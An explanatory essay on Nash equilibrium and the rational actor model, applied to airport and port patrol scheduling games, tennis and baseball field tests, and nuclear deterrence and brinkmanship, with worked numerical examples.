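# Nash equilibrium in security and deterrence games, and the limits of the rational actor model for predicting adversaries

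## What a Nash equilibrium is and what the rational actor model assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, which requires thinking about what the person expects and how they will respond. Since the middle of the twentieth century, analysts have used game theory to forecast what an adversary will do, such as which target an attacker will pick or whether a threat will prevent an invasion. The forecast is usually a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It relies on the rational actor model, which treats an adversary as one decision-maker with consistent preferences who picks the best means to its ends.

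A game consists of players, their available strategies, and their payoffs. A player is anything that chooses, so a country can count as one. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation where it might have to act. In the simplest games, each player acts once without seeing the other's move, so a strategy is just an action. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, as that player judges it. It need not track money or lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts even guilt among the consequences a player may weigh, and warns that one player's numbers cannot be compared with another's.

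A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. In some games, players do better by being unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can guess will lose, so it makes sense to randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a fixed probability to each action.

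*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to all the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same time, nobody would want to reconsider.

### Chicken, solved by hand

Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first and Bob's second.

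| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. A payoff of −10 for a crash and −1 for giving way alone means Ann is indifferent between giving way alone for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance of both giving way.

If Bob drives on, Ann does better to swerve (−1 against −10). If Ann swerves, Bob does better to drive on (1 against 0). So "Ann swerves, Bob drives on" is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is "Ann drives on, Bob swerves". Mutual swerving avoids the crash but is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by driving on while the other swerves.

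There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Suppose Bob drives on with probability *p*. Swerving then gives Ann −1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of −*p*. Driving on gives her −10 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 1 − 11*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* = 0.1. Ann then has no reason to prefer either action, or any mixture of them, and the same calculation applies to Bob. If each drives on with probability 0.1, neither can gain by changing. They crash 1% of the time, both swerve 81% of the time, and only one swerves the remaining 18% of the time. Each averages −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved.

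Some features of this solution should make a forecaster cautious. Each driver's probability depends on the *other* driver's payoffs, since it must leave the other indifferent. Suppose a crash becomes worse for Ann, at −100, while Bob's payoff stays at −10. In the new mixed equilibrium, Ann drives on exactly as often as before and Bob drives on only 1% of the time, the reverse of what most people would guess. Ann also has no particular reason to choose 0.1, because every probability gives her the same expected payoff against Bob's mixture. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, thought this made mixed equilibria potentially unstable. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) explains his remedy, which was to interpret the probabilities as beliefs. Ann need not randomize, because the 0.1 can represent Bob's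 uncertainty about what she will do. This interpretation is much more natural for crises between states.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure (unrandomised) strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may mix strategies. An analyst who can write down such a game can therefore always find an equilibrium, but there may be more than one. Nash noted that all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff in two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in other games. In Chicken, Ann gets 1, −1 or −0.1 depending on which equilibrium the drivers reach, and the table alone gives no basis for predicting which it will be. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, suggested in 1960 that players often settle such matters with information that is not in the table, such as shared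 past experience.

### From Princeton to nuclear strategy

The military took up game theory before economists did. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944. Its non-cooperative part dealt with two-person zero-sum games, which Harsanyi thought had very few real applications outside the military field. Kuhn and colleagues recall that American military agencies were at first the main funders of the research, and Nash acknowledged support from the Atomic Energy Commission in his 1950 note. The main centres were Princeton, where Nash was a student, and the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, which the US Air Force funded. The early applications were tactical, such as defence against missiles, duels between fighter aircraft, and the division of forces among several battlefields. The emphasis later moved to deterrence, the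 attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response, and to the work of Schelling, Herman Kahn and Henry Kissinger.

Researchers have doubted that Nash equilibrium predicts behavior for as long as the concept has existed. In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, set up an experiment to show that people would not necessarily play the equilibrium. Two players could each cooperate or defect. Each did better by defecting, whatever the other chose, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. Over 100 rounds the players did not keep to the equilibrium of mutual defection. Holt and Roth report that Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up a story about two prisoners to go with them, which gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name.

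Schelling applied the Prisoner's Dilemma to nuclear weapons. According to Amadae (2015), in the critical history *Deterrence*, he began by assuming that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to coexist, but concluded that the game was the accurate model because the stakes were so high and each side was unsure of the other's intentions. He proposed mutual assured destruction, in which each side keeps enough forces safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker. Amadae argues that this defence had to fail on its own premises, since a strictly calculating player has nothing to gain from retaliating once deterrence has failed. On this account, the same logic favoured plans to fight and prevail in a nuclear war, which President Carter made official policy in 1980. This seems to credit the game with a lot of influence, and Amadae's own narrative also gives a large part to the former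 defence secretary James Schlesinger. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, Zagare (2013) suggests that strategists liked games because abstraction let them keep "at least the semblance of objectivity" while they worked out how to deter a Soviet attack.

In the early 1960s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency funded a project on games of incomplete information, with Harsanyi and Selten as consultants. In these games, players do not know everything about the game, such as each other's payoffs, which is usually true of rival governments.

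### What "rational" means

Much of the dispute over the rational actor model is about what "rational" means. Zagare, a deterrence theorist replying to a critic who had found his theory too "rationalistic", uses the word in a thin sense. Players are rational when they take the actions they *perceive* will further their goals. Those goals may be wrong-headed, emotionally driven or based on misinformation, and pursuing them may end in disaster. He calls this instrumental rationality and says that most game theorists mean nothing more by "rational".

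In ordinary speech, "rationality" means something closer to good judgment, with a cool head, accurate information and a fair survey of the options. Zagare describes a demanding version, in which a nearly omniscient decision-maker weighs every possible course of action, and denies that game theory needs it. The two senses are a little less distinct than he suggests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an economically rational player must be able to rank outcomes, recognise which actions probably lead to which outcomes, and choose accordingly. The second of these abilities requires some correct beliefs about the world.

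Showing that an adversary is rational does not show that it will play its part in an equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each feel sure that the other will swerve, so both drive on and crash. Each picked the best action given what they believed, so both were instrumentally rational. But their choices were not an equilibrium, because neither was a best response to what the other actually did.

The thin sense of rationality allows much behaviour that people call irrational, including cruelty and recklessness. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king has his French prisoners killed in full view of the enemy. The Stanford entry points out that he might have had a strategic reason, since his own soldiers would then know what awaited them if they lost and would fight harder. Recklessness can be rational in the same sense. If Bob would rather crash than be seen to give way, so that a crash is worth −0.5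 to him and swerving alone −1, then driving on is his best response whatever Ann does.

A player with ordinary preferences and sound reasoning can still make a mistake if she misjudges her opponent. Suppose Ann has the payoffs in the table and believes that Bob will drive on with probability 0.05. She calculates an expected payoff of 0.45 for driving on and −0.05 for swerving, so she drives on. If the true probability is 0.5, her expected payoff is actually −4.5, compared with −0.5 for swerving.

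Such a permissive definition makes the claim that agents are rational impossible to refute. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson in defining utility, the quantity that payoffs measure, as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, so "agents maximise their utility" is true by definition. Zagare concedes that his own definition is a tautology, "albeit a most useful one". It is useful for organising an explanation, but an analyst who infers the adversary's payoffs from its actions after the event can make any action fit. To make a forecast, the analyst has to fix the payoffs beforehand, using other evidence. The forecast can then fail even if the adversary was rational throughout.

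### Predicting an adversary and choosing a plan

An equilibrium can be used to predict what players will do or to advise them on what they should do, and the arguments for these two uses differ.

The case for recommending a Nash equilibrium is simple when one adviser speaks to all the players. Holt and Roth note that if the advice were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it while the others followed it. Nash made a similar argument for equilibrium as a prediction in his 1950 thesis. A rational prediction should be unique, the players should be able to work it out for themselves, and knowing it should not lead anyone to depart from it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last condition. But the argument works only if the players know the game and its solution, and if there is just one solution, which is not the case in Chicken. Nash called it "quite strongly a rationalistic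 and idealizing interpretation".

The thesis also describes a second route to equilibrium, which hardly anyone noticed for decades. Nash imagined large populations of people who play the same game repeatedly with changing partners. They need not understand the game or reason about it, because they learn from experience what each action yields. If they have learned this and behaviour in the populations settles down, they will use only best responses, and their average behaviour will form an equilibrium. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, calls this the adaptive reading, as opposed to the rational one. But Jörgen Weibull showed at the 1994 seminar that people who merely copy one another can get stuck away from equilibrium, because they cannot copy an action that nobody uses.

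Which interpretation applies depends on the adversary. Smugglers who test the same border every week may learn roughly as Nash supposed. The adaptive argument is weakest in the crises that deterrence theorists most wanted to predict, because a government in a nuclear crisis cannot learn this way. Holt and Roth say that many military conflicts are unique to their time and place, so there is no history to learn from, and each side must guess what the other thinks, and what the other thinks it thinks.

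A defender choosing its own plan may not need to predict its opponent. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. In every two-person zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy similarly guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium mixture in Chicken has no such guarantee. If Ann plays it and Bob always drives on, she averages −1.9, whereas swerving would have given her −1. If a defender has good evidence that its opponent departs from equilibrium, its best plan is a best response to what the opponent actually does, which may be very different from its equilibrium strategy.

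Forecasting that an adversary will play its part in an equilibrium involves four claims, any of which can be false while the others are true. The first describes the players, their options and their payoffs, such as whether a crash is worth −10 or −0.5 to this driver. The second describes what each player believes about the game and about what the other side will do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats as separate sources of uncertainty. The third is about how players choose, and in the standard model they always take the option with the highest expected payoff, however small the margin. The fourth is that each side correctly expects what the other intends to do.

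## Predicting where an attacker will strike

A security game models a defender who has more places to protect than guards, and an attacker who picks one place to strike. American security agencies have used such games to plan patrols since 2007, so there is some record of how equilibrium reasoning works in practice.

### How the game works

The defender has a list of targets, such as airport terminals or flights, and a smaller number of guards. A plan gives each target a coverage probability, the chance that a guard is there at any given time. If each guard can watch one target, the probabilities add up to at most the number of guards. The defender draws each day's schedule at random from the plan.

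Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if a guard is present when the attacker strikes and one for each side if not. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) assumes in its formal definition that a guard's presence always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. What happens at other targets does not affect these payoffs. The attacker's expected payoff at a target is the coverage probability times the attacker's payoff if a guard is present, plus the remaining probability times the payoff if not.

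In the Stackelberg form, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender commits to a plan first. The attacker watches long enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded, though not where the guards will be on the day, and then strikes wherever the expected payoff is highest. For each possible plan, the defender works out which target the attacker would choose, and she adopts the plan under which that choice hurts her least. If two targets tie, the usual convention is that the attacker takes the one the defender prefers, since she can normally bring this about by shifting a little coverage.

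### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard can protect only one of two targets, A or B. An attacker gains 6 at A or 2 at B if the target is unguarded, and loses 2 if caught at either. The game is zero-sum.

Let *c* be the probability that the guard is at A. An attack on A then yields 6(1 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 6 − 8*c*, and an attack on B yields 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*), or 4*c* − 2. Raising *c* makes A less attractive and B more attractive. The attacker will choose the target with the higher yield, so the defender minimizes that yield by making the two equal. This gives *c* = 2/3, and an attack on either target then yields 2/3.

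| Time the guard spends at A | Attacker's gain at A | Attacker's gain at B | Best the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never | 6 | −2 | 6 |

With even coverage, the defender gives up 2, which is three times as much as under the best plan and no better than leaving B permanently open. Guarding in proportion to value puts the guard at A three quarters of the time. The defender then gives up 1, still more than under the best plan, because B is too exposed.

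To forecast the attacker's choice, suppose both sides move at once and the attacker strikes A with probability *a*. The defender's expected loss is 2 − 4*a* if she guards A and 8*a* − 2 if she guards B. In equilibrium these losses must be equal, or she would move the guard, so *a* = 1/3. The forecast is that the attacker strikes A, the richer target, only one time in three. A guard reduces the loss from an attack on A by 8 and from an attack on B by only 4, so attacks on A must be half as common as attacks on B to leave the defender indifferent.

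This forecast is weak for the same reason as the mixed equilibrium in Chicken. Both targets give the attacker an expected payoff of 0.67, so the attacker has no reason to stick to the predicted probability of one third, which depends only on the defender's payoffs.

The defender's plan is much more reliable, because an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game limits the attacker's average gain however the attacker chooses a target. Here the attacker gains 0.67 on average whether they always strike A, always strike B, or toss a coin.

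The defender does need the right payoffs. If she would lose 10 instead of 6 from an unguarded attack on A, then under the same plan an attack there loses her 2 on average. Guarding A three quarters of the time would have reduced that loss to 1.

The game also has to be zero-sum. Suppose that B is full of people, so the defender loses 12 if it is attacked while unguarded, but the attacker still gains only 2. Guarding A two thirds of the time still limits the attacker's gain to 0.67, but the defender now loses 0.67 if the attack comes at A and 7.33 if it comes at B. She can guard A slightly less than two thirds of the time, so that the attacker does a little better by choosing A, and expect to lose about 0.7. This works only if the attacker notices the small difference and acts on it. An imperfect response would not hurt her in the zero-sum game, but here it may greatly increase her loss. To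 avoid relying on the attacker's response, she can guard A just 36% of the time, which limits her loss to 3.09 at either target.

In the simultaneous game, the larger loss at B also raises the equilibrium probability of an attack on A from 33% to 64%, although nothing about the attacker has changed.

### When the attacker may not be watching

Some attackers will not study the patrols, perhaps because surveillance is risky or the guards are undercover. The simultaneous game, whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, then seems the better model. If the two models recommend different plans, a defender who does not know whether the attacker has studied her patrols will not know which plan to follow.

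In many games, committing publicly to a strategy leads to a different outcome from the Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one player earns 1 in the only Nash equilibrium but 2.5 by publicly committing to a coin toss between two actions. One of those actions earns less than the other whatever the opponent does, so without a commitment the opponent would never expect it. The player gains because the commitment changes what the opponent does.

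Having several equilibria does no harm in security games, unlike in Chicken. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash plans are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, and that any of them forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies. They also proved that every Stackelberg plan for the defender is a Nash plan if a guard who can cover a set of targets can instead be assigned to any smaller part of that set.

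The condition holds at an airport where each checkpoint covers one road, but not for air marshals, who must fly complete tours and so cannot protect an outbound flight without also covering the return. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a case with two pairs of targets and a single guard who must cover one pair or the other. The attacker wants to strike only the first pair, and an attack on one of its members would hurt the defender much more than an attack on the other. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard always covers the first pair, and the attacker strikes the member the defender most wants to protect. In the Stackelberg solution, the guard covers the second pair half the time, which makes the less damaging target in the first pair attractive enough that the attacker strikes it instead. This raises the defender's payoff from −2 to 9.5. When they tested generated games with similar constraints,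 the Stackelberg plan was extremely rarely not a Nash plan.

The Stackelberg and Nash plans differed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once. At some sites, any attack is a disaster and a guard can do little to limit the damage. Guarding such a site is worthwhile if the attacker is watching, because he may see the guard and go elsewhere. If he is not watching, the guard deters nobody and would do more good at another target. In one example with two simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg plan, which assumes the attacker is watching, guards such a site two thirds of the time, while the Nash plan, which assumes he is not, never does.

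The Stackelberg and Nash models can give the same plan for the defender but different forecasts of the attack. In the version of the two-target game with a loss of 12 at B, both models place the guard at A two thirds of the time, but the Stackelberg model predicts that the attacker will certainly strike A, while the Nash model puts the probability at only 64%.

### Los Angeles airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard

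Before August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport kept one vehicle checkpoint in place all day and moved it from road to road in a repeating sequence. They then began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, to schedule checkpoints and, from November, patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. For each time slot, the program builds a Stackelberg game from traffic or passenger volumes and the estimated damage an attack would do. It allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist group or an amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability. In the largest game for any one type, the police had 784 possible dog deployments and the attacker had eight terminals to choose from. The program solves for the police's best mixed strategy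 and draws a schedule from it, which officers can override.

The ARMOR game is not zero-sum, because its designers thought that even a captured attacker might benefit from the publicity. This is probably more realistic, but it means the guarantee in the simple two-target game does not carry over. Pita and colleagues say their schedules make the best use of the available officers and dogs if the rewards are accurate.

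The obvious way to test whether the system works would be to switch it on and off for months at a time and compare the results. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons for not running such a test. Everything else that affects security would have to stay constant, and attackers who watched a changing schedule would behave differently from attackers who watched a settled one. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) adds that turning off protection for an experiment would be impractical at best and unethical at worst.

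The developers instead had a mixture of simulations, laboratory games, police records and expert opinion. In the simulations, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule did better than six dogs spread evenly over the terminals, with an average payoff of 1.11 against −1.47. This result assumes that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond to them optimally, so it shows only how much the schedule gains against the attacker it was built for. The results on sensitivity to the inputs are mixed. Taylor and colleagues found that quadrupling the defender's losses from successful attacks hardly changed the plans, but they also warned that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can arbitrarily change the best schedule.

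According to police records, checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, and seven stops in January 2009 alone turned up firearms. Jain and colleagues caution against reading much into the comparison because the number of checkpoints had changed. Taylor and colleagues explain that a bigger security budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints at a time instead of one. More fundamentally, catching more drug offenders tells us very little about the attacker in the model, because someone driving to an airport with drugs in the car has not studied the patrols and chosen among terminals.

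The police kept using the software, which Jain and colleagues consider perhaps the most conclusive evidence in its favour. This is good evidence that the police found it useful, but it would have been useful even if its model of the attacker were badly wrong, because the old schedules had obvious patterns, people are bad at randomising by hand, and the program saved officers work.

The Federal Air Marshal Service began using a related program, IRIS, in a pilot on international flights in October 2009. The targets are flights, the guards are marshals, and the constraints come from the tours the marshals fly. In tests using hypothetical payoffs and a week of real flights, with 2,571 flights in the largest region, a uniform random allocation did 19% worse than the program's plan. The service ran its own evaluation and told the developers that the system met its requirements, but would not disclose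 the details.

PROTECT, which has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011, has the fullest public record. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a game with nine patrol areas. Each patrol is a round trip from the base, and longer activities at a site have a better chance of catching an attacker. A firm of risk analysts estimated the economic damage and loss of life at each target. The developers made the game zero-sum for simplicity. They also replaced the perfectly rational attacker with one who picks better targets more often but not always.

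Crews patrolled differently under PROTECT, according to patrol logs. Earlier patrols had dipped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and crews had visited some of the more valuable targets irregularly. Both patterns disappeared, and the U.S. Coast Guard reports more patrols at high-value sites. A team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. With no extra boats or money, crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where no such reports had been documented before. But An and colleagues credit this to both PROTECT and better guidance from the mock attackers, so the effect of the schedule alone is unknown.

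Milind Tambe, the computer scientist who led this research, co-wrote the published evaluations of all three systems. He also co-wrote *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using the same games to audit AI systems and credits security games with saving the US government over $100 million. The figure may well be right, but patrols can cost less even if the forecast of where attackers would strike is wrong.

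### Why quiet years teach so little

None of these evaluations compares the forecast with the choices of real terrorists, because there are hardly any to compare it with. In the two-target game, a defender might want to know whether attackers strike A a third of the time, as in the equilibrium, or half the time, as if they tossed a coin. She would need about 65 attacks to have an 80% chance of telling these apart at the usual 5% significance level. A single attack on A would be only one and a half times as likely under the coin toss as under the equilibrium.

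A long spell without attacks is even harder to interpret. ARMOR's game allows an attacker to stay away, and one of the two attacker types that Pita and colleagues simulated does so when there are two checkpoints. An absence of attacks is therefore consistent with the model, but also with a model that has quite different payoffs, or with nobody having planned an attack. Taylor and colleagues call the number of attacks deterred "a generally unmeasurable counterfactual". They also point out that an attacker whom ARMOR discouraged might have gone to another target, which would be a success for the airport but not necessarily for anyone else.

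### Tennis serves, penalty kicks and fastballs

Unlike counter-terrorism, sport provides thousands of repetitions of nearly the same zero-sum game, each with a recorded winner. A tennis player can serve to the left or right of the receiver, and a footballer taking a penalty can kick to either side of the goalkeeper. Researchers can test two predictions of equilibrium without knowing anyone's payoffs in advance. All the options a player uses should succeed equally often, because otherwise the player would use the better one more. Each choice should also be independent of the last, because an opponent could exploit a pattern.

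Early field studies gave equilibrium predictions some support. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied championship tennis in 2001, and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied professional penalty kicks in 2003. In both sports, the success rates on the two sides were statistically indistinguishable, although the tennis players switched sides too often for random play. But with only about 3,200 serves, the tennis study could easily have missed a moderate departure from equilibrium. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* makes the same criticism of field studies in general, and notes that laboratory subjects had departed from equilibrium by large margins.

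Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) returned to tennis in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, using nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. They developed a new statistical test because the older ones are not valid on so much data. Win rates for men fit the theory very closely, and those for women somewhat less well. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones. With a sample this large, the close fit is unlikely to be the result of a test too weak to detect departures from equilibrium.

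Evidence from baseball and American football, by contrast, suggests that professionals depart from equilibrium play. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) examined more than three million pitches and 125,000 football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs and football teams passed too little, even though the options they underused produced better results. Players and coaches also switched between options more often than they would have by chance. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these mistakes could add up to two wins a year for a baseball team and more than half a win a season for a football team, which are large gains in industries that spend so much on winning.

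It is not clear why the sports differ. A server has few options and sees the result immediately, whereas the value of a pitch or a running play depends partly on what it sets up later. That makes the right mixture harder to learn and perhaps harder for researchers to measure. Patterns over time are weaker evidence than unequal success rates, because a player who has just hit one spot may find it easier to hit again.

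The tennis result supports the theory's prediction about defenders more directly than its prediction about attackers. The server is like the attacker, and the receiver is like the defender. If serves to both sides win equally often, receivers must be dividing their attention about correctly, because their anticipation makes the two sides equally good for the server. How often the server should serve to each side depends on how much the receiver gains by guessing right, which cannot be inferred from those win rates.

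Professional players also have years of practice against opponents who punish their mistakes, whereas a terrorist may attack only once. Poachers are a better match, and *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) notes that they strike often enough to leave useful data. But they generally put little effort into watching the patrols first, so the assumption that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities is weakest for the attackers we have the best evidence about.

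## Predicting whether a threat will deter

The attacker in a security game mostly chooses between targets, but a government considering an invasion must first decide whether to attack at all. Its rivals hope the prospect of a fight will deter it. In the simplest deterrence game, a challenger either holds back or challenges. If he challenges, the defender either yields or fights.

Suppose that holding back is worth 0 to the challenger, a challenge is worth *V* if the defender yields, and a fight costs him *C*. If he believes that she will fight with probability *p*, challenging is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* on average. He does better to hold back when this is negative, which means when

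*p* > *V*/(*V* + *C*).

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) derived the same rule with *V* set to 1. The table applies this rule to two challengers who would each lose 4 in a fight.

| | Chance of a fight needed to deter | Value of challenging if *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.3 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gains 1 if the defender yields** | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
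| **Gains 3 if the defender yields** | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

A 30% chance of a fight deters the first challenger but not the second, and a 10% chance deters neither. Each challenger acts on his own estimate of that chance, which may be far from the true one. If the defender is 90% likely to fight but a challenger puts the chance at 10%, he will challenge and a war will probably follow.

A more painful fight lowers the threshold. If *C* doubles to 8, a 27% chance of a fight is enough to deter the more ambitious challenger. The threshold also depends on the value of holding back. Zagare complains in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that most deterrence theorists have ignored this value. Suppose the first challenger's position is getting worse, so that he loses 1 by doing nothing. His threshold rises from 20% to 40%, and a 30% chance of a fight no longer deters him, even though the defender's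 threat hasn't changed.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

A challenger who knows the defender's payoffs can work out *p*. Suppose the defender loses 1 by yielding and 10 by fighting. Once challenged, she does better by yielding, so *p* is zero and he challenges. Game theorists call this method backward induction because it starts with the last move.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the defender plans to fight and the challenger therefore holds back. The plan does not lower the defender's payoff, because she never has to carry it out. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1975 to exclude such equilibria. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response at every point where that player might have to move, including points the players never reach. The plan to fight fails this test because a defender who faced a challenge would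 abandon it.

Making the threatened war more destructive does not help. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, even a 0.1% chance of war is enough to deter a challenger who stands to gain 1. But a defender who would lose only 1 by yielding has even less reason to fight than before. Threats of nuclear retaliation over anything short of national survival have this problem.

Some threats are easy to believe. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had needed to recalculate whether it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a deliberate policy choice. Most of the literature on deterrence is about threats like the one to defend Poland.

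Zagare argues that classical deterrence theory, the Cold War work of Schelling, Kenneth Waltz and others, never solved this problem consistently. Many of these theorists modelled a nuclear crisis as Chicken, in which mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. To explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, Zagare says, theorists have to treat each government as rational when a threat deters it but irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. He thinks this inconsistency is fatal because contradictory assumptions can yield any prediction.

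The charge is fair against anyone who assumes that the defender will retaliate. In Chicken, though, it applies only when the players do not randomise. The mixed equilibrium allows both long periods of restraint and an occasional disaster without contradiction, although it is a poor basis for a forecast for the reasons already given.

### Commitment and chance

The classical reply is that a defender can change the game before the challenge comes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. American troops in Europe were meant to reduce the United States' freedom of action. Schelling describes their acknowledged purpose as convincing the Soviet Union that a war there would involve the United States whether it wanted that or not. A public promise can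 change the defender's future payoffs. Suppose she would lose 1 by yielding and 10 by fighting. If breaking the promise would raise her loss from yielding to 12, she would rather fight, and the threat passes Selten's test.

These devices work only if the commitment is real and the challenger knows about it. They also leave the defender with a war she did not want if he challenges anyway. Schelling's third answer, "the threat that leaves something to chance", reduces both problems. Schelling observed that threatening that one *might* act is normally weak, because it admits that one still has a choice. The exception is when the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control.

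Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver accelerates until a fatal crash is a real possibility and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The driver only has to be willing to run that risk for a short time, not to kill them both. If every speed below sixty were perfectly safe and sixty meant certain death, the threat would be useless, because the driver would never reach sixty and the hitchhiker would know it. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the risk comes from false alarms, panic, misread intentions and commanders who exceed their orders. Schelling thought that a main function of limited war was to raise this risk.

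Schelling also worked out how large the risk should be. Let *P* be the probability that the challenge comes despite the threat, perhaps because the defender has misjudged the challenger or the challenger cannot control his own forces. The defender gets 1 if the threat works, 0 if it fails without disaster, and −*Y* if disaster follows. A threat that carries a risk *r* of disaster if it fails is worth (1 − *P*) − *PrY* to her. With *P* = 0.1 and *Y* = 20, threatening certain disaster is worth −1.1, so she would do better to make no threat. A risk just over 20%, enough to deter a challenger with *V* = 1 and *C* = 4, is worth about 0.5. If *P* rises to 0.25, a threat has positive value only if the risk is below 15%, which is too small to deter this challenger, so no threat is worth making.

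That calculation assumes the defender has already committed herself to the lottery. If she can still choose after the challenge, she gains from running a risk only if it may persuade the challenger to withdraw. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the challenger has gained 1, and the defender stands to lose 3. He would withdraw rather than face a risk of war above about 1%, while she would accept a risk of up to 3% to make him withdraw. This is brinkmanship, a contest over who will tolerate more risk, and the side that cares more about the issue has the advantage. But each side has to guess how much the other cares. In many real crises, someone also still has to decide whether to escalate, which again raises the question of whether the threat is credible.

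Military strength hardly matters in the standard model of nuclear brinkmanship. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added it by assuming a trade-off between using more power and keeping the nuclear risk low. In his model, the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, points out that this explains restraint, as in the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, but not the massive Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956. In Schram's model, the nuclear risk depends on how long the fighting lasts, because a longer war leaves more time for accidents. Evenly matched armies fight longest, so overwhelming force can reduce the risk.

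In Schram's model, the defender first chooses her forces, which determine her chance of winning a conventional war. To deter the challenger, she must be strong enough that she is willing to fight and the challenger is not. Suppose both sides value the prize at *v* and each loses *k* per unit of time at war, including the nuclear danger, and set a constant for the pace of the war to 1. Her chance of winning must then be at least 1 − *v*/*k* for her to be willing to fight, and at least *v*/*k* for the challenger to be unwilling. The table shows invented cases in which nuclear danger raises *k* from 10 to 12.

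| Value of the prize | Nuclear danger | Chance of winning needed for her to fight | Needed to put him off | Needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | Yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Nuclear danger lets the defender manage with weaker forces when both sides value the prize highly. When both value it less, the danger makes her more reluctant to fight, so she needs stronger forces to compensate. Schram gives West Germany as an example of a highly valued prize, and he thinks that both sides cared less in many crises outside Europe. The model does not cover threats to a state's existence, or crises in which nuclear danger arose without a conventional war, such as the Cuban crisis of 1962.

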